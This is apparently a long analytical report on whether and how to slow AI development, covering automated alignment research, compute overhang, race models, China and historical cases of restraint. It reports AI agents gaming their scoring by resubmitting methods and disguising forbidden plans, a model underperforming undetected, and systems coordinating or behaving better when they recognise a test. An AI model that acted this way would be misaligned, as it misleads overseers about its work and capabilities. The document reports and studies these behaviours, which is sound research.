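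This is the clearest case for delay, but it depends on how long the chain of research steps is, and nobody knows that. If the chain took only three years, hiring more people would be enough. Theorists might also spend a decade of delay studying machines quite unlike the ones companies eventually build. "The Off-Switch Game", for example, proves its result without a language model but leaves open how to build its robot.

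Other work needs the newest models. Researchers could not have studied how GPT-6 Astra underperforms undetected in a model that was unable to do so. A long halt in training has diminishing returns for this work, because researchers cannot study failures that appear only in more capable systems until those systems exist. Several shorter waits would help them more, each long enough to study one model properly before developers train the next.

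### Safety research done by AI

If AI can do safety research itself, a year of delay might allow much more than a year of ordinary work. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, to fix ten failures in much smaller models. Reliable ways to test for all ten failures were already known.

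| Failure | What the small model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with a user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false, under pressure |
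| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. For each attempt, a researcher proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The researcher then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the small model. A separate program scored the outcome, and the researcher used the score to choose its next attempt. The researchers were not allowed to copy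 answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, so a method that raised a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 closed half the gap. They combined the scores on three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which heavily penalises a method that barely improves one of them. With two tests, for example, closing 81 per cent of the gap on one and 1 per cent on the other gives √(0.81 × 0.01), or 9 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 41 per cent. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

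For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for wider testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They usually did well in audits by Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated adversarial conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent.

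The comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck, and choosing the highest score favours the lucky ones. Researchers at a leading company might also have done better with more time and resources.

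The difference in cost may matter more than which researchers did better. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips that train the small models. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, one human cost $1,200 for eight hours. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

Another experiment is closer to what AI companies hope to do, using each model to help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The experiment used only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some training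 with alignment-relevant data, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

All of this depends on having a test to improve on. Nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempt at improvement slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Their warning is a strong reason for delay, even though their results seem at first to make delay less necessary.

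The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. The monitors caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might interfere with the scoring.

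The study's first version had a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production, which is another reason for caution.

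A long wait is probably unnecessary for failures that people can already measure easily. The main constraint is finding the other failures and building good tests for them. AI may help with that too, but a person then has to judge whether its tests measure the right thing. A pause would lose much of its benefit if it banned developers from using their existing models for safety research.

### What builds up during a pause

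Opponents of a pause often argue that it creates problems for later. During the pause, computing gets cheaper and researchers find better methods, and developers can use all these improvements at once when it ends. This unused potential is called an *overhang*.

Suppose better methods make computing three times as useful each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. The same budget then buys 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much *effective computing* (computing adjusted for better methods) each year. If both trends continue during a two-year pause in large training runs, the budget buys 4.2², or about 18 times as much, by the end. But researchers develop methods partly by trying them in large runs. If the pause slows the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the budget buys (1.5 × 1.4)², or about 4 times as much.

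The table shows the effective computing in the largest training run on a fixed budget, with today's run as 1.

| Case | Today | After one year | After two years | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 4.2-fold |
| Pause, methods improve as before | 1 | 1 | 17.6 | 17.6-fold |
| Pause, methods slow down | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4-fold |

Developers also reach 18 after two years without a pause, so the pause does not make them reach it sooner. The complaint is about the size of the jump. Without a pause, they would have a year to learn from a model at 4.2 before training one at 18. After a pause, they might go straight from 1 to 18, and what they knew about the old model might not apply to the new one.

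Developers don't have to take the jump all at once. After the pause, a developer could train a model at 4 and study it before going on to 18. Developers would be tempted to skip that step, particularly if a competitor seemed likely to, so a pause that ended without any limit on the next training run would be badly designed.

If the pause slows improvement in methods, there is much less to worry about, because the jump is barely larger than an ordinary year's progress. Developers would also need almost another year at the old speed to reach 18, so the two-year pause would delay that level by about one year.

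These figures assume a fixed budget. A company that saved its training budget during both years and spent it all on the next run would have three times as much money, so the 18-fold jump would become about 53-fold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls unused computing power "dry tinder" that could cause very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. The group worries about this more for international agreements, which could last for years or decades, than for a pause in one country. It also notes that companies might prepare training data for use after a pause, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

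### Early or late

If a country or company can delay AI for only a limited time, it has to choose when to do so. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, which suggests that the United States can't slow down alone for much longer than that.

The group would rather use most of that time late. Each month is more useful then, because progress just before superintelligence is likely to be fast and dangerous, and AI systems will be able to do more of the safety work. In Bostrom's timing model, pausing late also works better, for a similar reason. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030.

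The type of rule affects when the delay comes. If developers may use only a fixed share of their computing for research, most of the delay comes at fairly low levels of capability. If they may use only models at least nine months old for AI research, more of the delay comes later, when new models would otherwise have sped up the work most.

Waiting to pause is risky, however, because the pause may never happen. A government could change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had passed the threshold until it had passed a more dangerous one. Suppose a month of safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk now, but 3 per cent just before AI becomes dangerously capable. A year's pause would then remove about 11 per cent of the risk if it happened now and about 31 per cent if it happened later. Saving the pause for later is better only if it has more than about a 37 per cent chance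 of happening.

Small early delays can improve that chance by setting a precedent and giving regulators practice. Everyone in the group favoured trying moderate pacing immediately. Some thought aggressive pacing would also clearly be good now, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly. By December, Lifland was arguing for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. That diplomatic reason could justify an early pause even if the safety research done during it achieved little.

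### Changing the order

Developers can also try to make safeguards arrive sooner. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes *differential technological development* as slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that increase safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who later developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to introduce the idea to more researchers and policymakers, and examined where it was likely to be practical.

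If dangerous AI is five years away and a reliable safeguard is six, a developer can close the gap by delaying the AI for a year or by finishing the safeguard a year sooner. The second option is attractive because it doesn't delay cures that the AI could help find.

Safety methods often make AI more capable or more useful. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, it becomes better at doing what people ask and much easier to sell. A model that makes fewer things up is safer in a hospital, and more hospitals will buy it. The income can pay for the next model. Automated safety research has the same problem, since an AI system that can improve a training method for honesty can probably improve one for programming.

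AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could reliably separate them. It suggests requiring companies to publish the work they do with computing set aside for safety. A company that secretly used this computing for capability research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to the models they sell.

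A researcher may defend her project by saying that it helps safety more than capability. Suppose safety needs ten more years and dangerous AI is eight years away. If her project takes a year off the safety work and six months off the capability work, the gap shrinks from 2 years to 1.5. But if the safety work is a ten-year series of ideas that each depend on the last, and her project doesn't shorten it, safety still needs ten years while dangerous AI arrives in 7.5. The gap then grows to 2.5 years, even if she spent nearly all her time on safety.

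### How to tell whether a delay worked

If a company waits a year and no disaster happens, it has learned very little about whether waiting helped, because there might have been no disaster anyway. To show that waiting helped, it would need evidence that dangerous capabilities arrived later than they otherwise would have, and that AI at a given level of capability had become safer.

To estimate how much time pacing gains, evaluators could track a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results on many tests into one score. If a company's best models had been improving by 12 points a year but improved by 6 during a year of pacing, that would suggest that pacing had delayed its progress by about six months. The evaluators would have to include unreleased models, or a company could appear to slow down by holding back a release. AI Futures Project notes that companies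 might also train their models to do badly on the tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

To measure whether a delay improved safety, evaluators could write new tests before it began and keep them secret. After the delay, the developer would use the new methods to train a model only as capable as the old one. A fall in serious misbehaviour from, say, 4 per cent of the secret tests to 1 per cent would be good evidence of progress. The same fall on public tests would be weaker evidence, because the developer could have trained for them. When Chen and colleagues let their automated researchers improve a model on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

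Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, evaluators can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Those tests would have to resemble real use. The calculation would not hold if copies of the system could coordinate, as they did in July, or if the system behaved better because it recognised the test.

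Testing how well researchers can predict AI failures might reveal more than counting the failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which new failures the next generation of AI will have, using only what people know about earlier generations. Human researchers could also write down, before each large training run, what they expect to go wrong and how often. If their forecasts were much better after a year's delay, they would have learned something useful for the next model. It would be worrying if a year of new papers brought no improvement in the forecasts.

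## If one developer slows down, do the others take its place?

Even if a company uses a delay well, a competitor could launch a more dangerous system in the meantime. "If we don't build it, someone else will" is probably the most common argument against restraint. Governments say it about China, companies about one another, and engineers about whoever would take their job. The argument holds only if others would take the careful developer's place and the outcome would be worse than if that developer had carried on.

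### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

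A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two fully hostile teams, μ is 1, and neither team knows how skilled anyone is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth *s*, its safety level. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a 0.01 chance of disaster. The gain is 0.01*s* and the cost is 0.005, so both teams keep cutting until *s* is 0.5. Whoever wins then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With *n* teams, the general result is

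*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. The table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
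|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, teams' knowledge of where they stand can raise it too. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge don't have these reasons to take risks. But the researchers also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust and reach the agreements that would lower hostility.

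In the model, there is one exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With hostility at 0.5 and μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

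Developers could reduce hostility between them by promising to share extremely large profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. A company that will receive part of a rival's profits has less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study this arrangement.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate what happens when every team responds to the others. They do not examine a leader who refuses to reduce safety, but their rules can be used to calculate that case. Suppose two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If it insisted on full safety, the second team could win with any safety level below 0.8, and would choose one just below 0.8 because cutting further would only add to its own danger. The second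 team would take the leader's place, but the risk of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

So even if another developer would take the leader's place, the world may be safer when the leader holds back. The leader still has a selfish reason to carry on, because it loses the race by stopping. This benefit also depends on the second team understanding the danger. A team that thought the danger was imaginary might cut safety much further than it needed to, and the leader's restraint could then achieve nothing or make things worse.

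*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. They played a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. If companies behave like these players, a leader that races ahead may make its rivals more reckless, and a leader that slows down may make them less so. But the leader that slowed down might become reckless itself once a rival had overtaken it.

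### Two companies, two different problems

A smaller example shows why companies that would all prefer a careful industry may still rush. Two companies each choose to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful company gets 0.

| A company's own result | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | 0 |
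| It rushes | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because a company that was certain its rival would be careful would still do better by rushing.

Now suppose the danger they share cuts the result for a company that rushes alone from 4 to 2. If the other company is careful, a company gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If the other company rushes, it gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Each company now does best by doing whatever the other does. If a company thinks the other will be careful with probability *q*, it can expect 3*q* on average from being careful and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from rushing, so being careful is better when *q* is above one half. The companies can now solve their problem by convincing each other that they will be careful.

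Which of these describes AI depends on how large the danger is and on what the companies believe about it. Suppose a lone rusher gets 4 if nothing goes wrong and nothing if there is a disaster. Rushing alone is then worth less than 3 once the chance of disaster is above 25 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 40 per cent would be careful if it could trust its rival. But a rival that puts it at 10 per cent expects 3.6 from rushing alone, so it would rush anyway, and one such company is enough to give the others a reason to rush too.

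A company that cared only about its own results would also ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe, since nearly all the victims would be people outside the company. This makes the first version of the game more likely than you would expect from the size of the danger to humanity.

For ordinary failures, the company that cuts corners bears more of the harm. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback hurts only the player who ignored safety, and it becomes more likely the more often that player did so. This fits a company that loses customers because its phone assistant pays their bills twice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that someone exposes the careless company, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. In the two-company example, a 25 per cent chance of exposure would wipe out the advantage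 of being the only company to rush. Outside evaluators could therefore give even a company that doesn't believe in the danger more reason to be careful, provided its customers would leave after reading the evaluators' findings.

Governments can face the same competitive pressure as developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

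Frontier AI seems to be a mixture of the two games. Among companies whose leaders take catastrophe seriously, the main obstacle may be trust. When Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, as a company would if it were willing to be careful as long as its rival was too. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and companies or governments that think the danger is small still have a strong incentive to rush.

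### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders used a version of the argument that someone else will build it to justify starting another AI company. They reasoned that if several developers are going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful one at the frontier can improve how the rest behave. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can use, and he thinks its responsible practices attract talented people, whom competitors then try to win back by copying those practices. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

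Amodei's best evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

In the first version of the two-company game, being careful lowers a company's payoff by 1, whatever the other does. If a reputation for care attracted staff and customers who raised that payoff by more than 1, both companies would choose to be careful without having to trust each other. This is a simple example of the race to the top, and a good answer to the claim that competition can only make companies worse.

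Leading by example works best for practices that require little sacrifice and are easy for outsiders to see. A company can publish a risk report and still release its next model on time. Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice, because the company gives up some of the technical lead that attracts staff and customers.

Amodei admits to a "real tension". The race to the top works better if Anthropic leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He believes the company's record justifies the strategy overall, and says Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

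Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He likes the recruitment story, though he suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. His main objection is that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so getting everyone to adopt them sooner isn't worth the acceleration. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead by example to some extent.

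That last point is damaging because it means Anthropic could perhaps give up some speed and keep much of its influence. Nobody knows how much, and the chief executive's recruitment stories can't settle it. They show that competitors notice what candidates want, but the strategy succeeds only if it lowers the risk by more than the extra speed raises it.

### China

When American politicians say that someone else will build AI if the United States doesn't, they usually mean China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that Amodei said his "toughest dilemma" was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow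 down. Trump said that the United States leads and that "whoever wins AI wins".

How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at about a year. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. thezvi also estimates a larger lead than Amodei does. Copying a known method is usually easier than finding the next one, and thezvi particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

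Chinese state media describe a closer race. *China Daily* cited the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which perform well at a much lower cost, as proof that American restrictions have failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Many customers have switched to cheaper models like these. But a cheap model can be popular without being at the frontier, and a state newspaper has an interest in making the gap look small.

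A country with a one-year lead can delay by one year in total before it loses the lead, however it spreads out the delay. Suppose China is a year behind the United States and keeps working at the present American speed, while the United States slows to half that speed. After two years, the United States has made one year's progress and China has made two, so they are level. The United States has reached that point one year later than it otherwise would have.

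One year is the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that the United States probably needs China's cooperation. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, although Amodei never says so outright. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while also trying to slow China down.

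The calculation assumes that China's rate of progress doesn't depend on America's. Amodei has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, which means training less capable models on its answers. If they rely heavily on distillation, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and America could delay for more than a year before losing a one-year lead.

Amodei also wants to make the lead longer. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing objected within two days. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry said his warning about a Chinese lead was fearmongering. The state-backed *Global Times*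 called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

*China Daily* complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose plan includes coordination with China on safety. But he is asking a rival to cooperate while trying to cut off its supply of chips, so Beijing might understandably doubt his motives. The same newspaper called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may escape human control. So Beijing's hostility to this proposal doesn't show that it would reject every other one.

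In the race model's formula, Δ/*e*, export controls may increase Δ by lengthening America's lead, which would let it be more careful, but they may also increase *e* by making the two countries more hostile to each other. If they doubled both, the leader would be no more careful than before.

thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, China among them. That would show how much of his opposition depends on competition. China's agreement would not answer his other reasons for rejecting a pause, which are AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely.

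### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

An engineer at an AI company might think the company should stop but expect somebody else to take her job if she left. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His central example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that another scientist would otherwise do it. Most people distrust this argument, since a hired killer could say the same, but it is hard to refute if one judges actions by their consequences.

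Glover distinguishes the argument that someone else will do the work anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans, each has clearly harmed somebody. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. In the same way, if 1,000 engineers together bring a dangerous launch forward by 1,000 hours, each is responsible for one hour, even if nobody would notice an hour's difference.

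This doesn't refute the weapons scientist's argument, because his replacement would add the same amount of harm. Asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs doesn't help either. A fair version of that question has to assume that someone else would otherwise take each job, and the answer is then usually the same as before.

Glover thinks the better reply is to consider the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work could do something useful instead, while his replacement might not have chosen useful work anyway. The scientist who refuses can also criticise the weapons programme without seeming a hypocrite, and his refusal may slightly change what his colleagues think is respectable. That may lead others to refuse, who may influence still more people. Glover calls this a spiral, and writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures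 are less".

Amodei's recruitment story is an example of this from the AI industry. If several candidates tell a company why they turned it down, the company may change its practices even if it fills every vacancy. Most of this effect is lost if candidates don't give a reason.

Side effects can sometimes favour taking the job, as they might for a scientist Glover describes, who has a large family, little influence and almost no hope of other work. Some people would say he should still refuse because he would be complicit. A getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery even if the gang could easily have found another driver.

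Complicity helps explain why a person can deserve blame for something that would have happened anyway. But a person is complicit only if the work is wrong. Almost everyone agrees that robbery is wrong, whereas the engineer's colleagues may sincerely believe their model will save lives. She has to decide whether the company is acting wrongly before she can know whether she is complicit.

A related reply appeals to integrity. Bernard Williams described a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free the other nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams denied it was obvious that the traveller should accept, though he did not say the traveller should refuse. He argued that people's moral feelings are part of who they are, so someone who treats his horror at killing as merely an unpleasant sensation loses part of himself.

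Glover answers that people can examine a moral feeling and reject it without losing their integrity, as an atheist can reject the guilt he feels for staying in bed on Sunday. He also suspects that people confuse judging an action with judging a person. We might admire a traveller who could not bring himself to shoot, and still think he decided wrongly. We would admire him less if he said he had let nineteen people die to protect his integrity.

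This reply is strong when refusing would lead to nineteen deaths. It is much weaker when someone else would do the engineer's work anyway, because her refusal then does little or no harm to others, and what she gives up to keep her conscience clear is her own.

### When a replacement really exists

How easily a company can replace an engineer depends on what she does. It can usually replace an ordinary programmer in a few weeks. Replacing one of the few people who know how to manage a very large training run may take many months, and her successor may be less good at it.

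Filling her job also doesn't mean the field has replaced her. If the company hires from a competitor, the competitor has a vacancy, and the industry as a whole still has one specialist fewer. The size of the loss depends on how many new people higher pay attracts. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in pay brings *a* per cent more people into the field and makes companies employ *b* per cent fewer. When one person leaves and pay rises slightly as a result, newcomers make up a fraction

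*a*/(*a* + *b*)

of the loss. For programmers, *a* might be 4 and *b* might be 1, so newcomers would replace 80 per cent of one who left. For scarce specialists who take years to train, *a* might be only 0.2 and *b* 0.8, so they would replace just 20 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how someone can be easy for her employer to replace and hard for the industry to replace.

AI may make people more replaceable. If systems like the automated alignment researchers take over more of the work, a resignation will slow that work less. An engineer who hopes to slow her company by resigning may therefore have more effect if she does it now than in a few years.

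If a careful safety researcher leaves, her replacement may have different values and be less careful, so the work may go on at the same speed and become more dangerous. This is a good reason for some people to stay, but it is also easy to believe wrongly, because almost everybody thinks they are more careful than their likely replacement.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on the atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one. He thought Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using his by threatening to retaliate. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he said this argument let him "still [his] conscience". He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos.

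In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

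*Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why others stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, Rotblat thought, had no moral scruples and were happy to let other people decide how to use their work.

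His departure did not stop the bomb. It also had few of the side effects Glover hoped for, because the project's intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. If he had been free to explain, one or two might have followed him, though their reasons for staying suggest that most would not have.

His later influence was much greater. He moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from different countries met to discuss nuclear weapons. He and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. It is hard to say how much of this depended on his leaving early, since some former colleagues who stayed until the end also joined him at Pugwash.

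Rotblat's story is a warning to anyone who works on AI only because a rival might get there first. His colleagues had joined a race against Germany, and nearly all kept going after Germany dropped out. By then they had other reasons to continue, and leaving had become difficult. Forty years later, even Rotblat could not promise that he would act differently in a similar situation.

*Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908* suggests writing down in advance what would make you leave a project, and separating events that would definitely make you leave from those that would only make you seriously consider it. An engineer who joined an AI company because of China might write that she would leave if China agreed to stop and outside inspectors confirmed it. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but this is less specific because he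 has not said what evidence would convince him.

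## What has happened when AI developers held back?

Joseph Rotblat could withdraw only his own work from the bomb project, but a company can stop a project altogether. AI developers have partly stopped projects several times since 2019, either by keeping a finished model from the public or by interrupting training. The table compares eight cases.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check? |
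|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | 9 months | Little | Mostly |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022–23 | Public release | About 6 months | Perhaps an early lead in chatbots | Only afterwards |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by its own account | Partly |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost", but no total | Partly |
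| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training and some cyber tests | Several weeks | No figure | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | No figure | Not the repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Public release | Shelved | A product planned for October | No |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Part of a short lead | Not the original date |

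### Finished models that companies kept back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but published only the smallest version. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and false news. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, as the blog Tech Trenches notes. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

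OpenAI lost little by delaying, because it was not yet selling its models. The delay didn't keep others from having the technology for long, since two young computer scientists published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. The lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary. Releasing the model in stages let outside researchers study the smaller versions first, which most later delays have not allowed.

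Anthropic probably gave up more with its first model. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research and held back the release for roughly six months, until March 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in about September 2022, its decision to wait delayed the arrival of such chatbots by only about two months. But Anthropic may have lost the chance to make Claude the best-known chatbot.

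Other delays were much shorter. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says he postponed the release even though competitors were launching models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared. Amodei called the decision to postpone painful, and given the pressure to release, even this short delay is fair evidence that he took the warning seriously.

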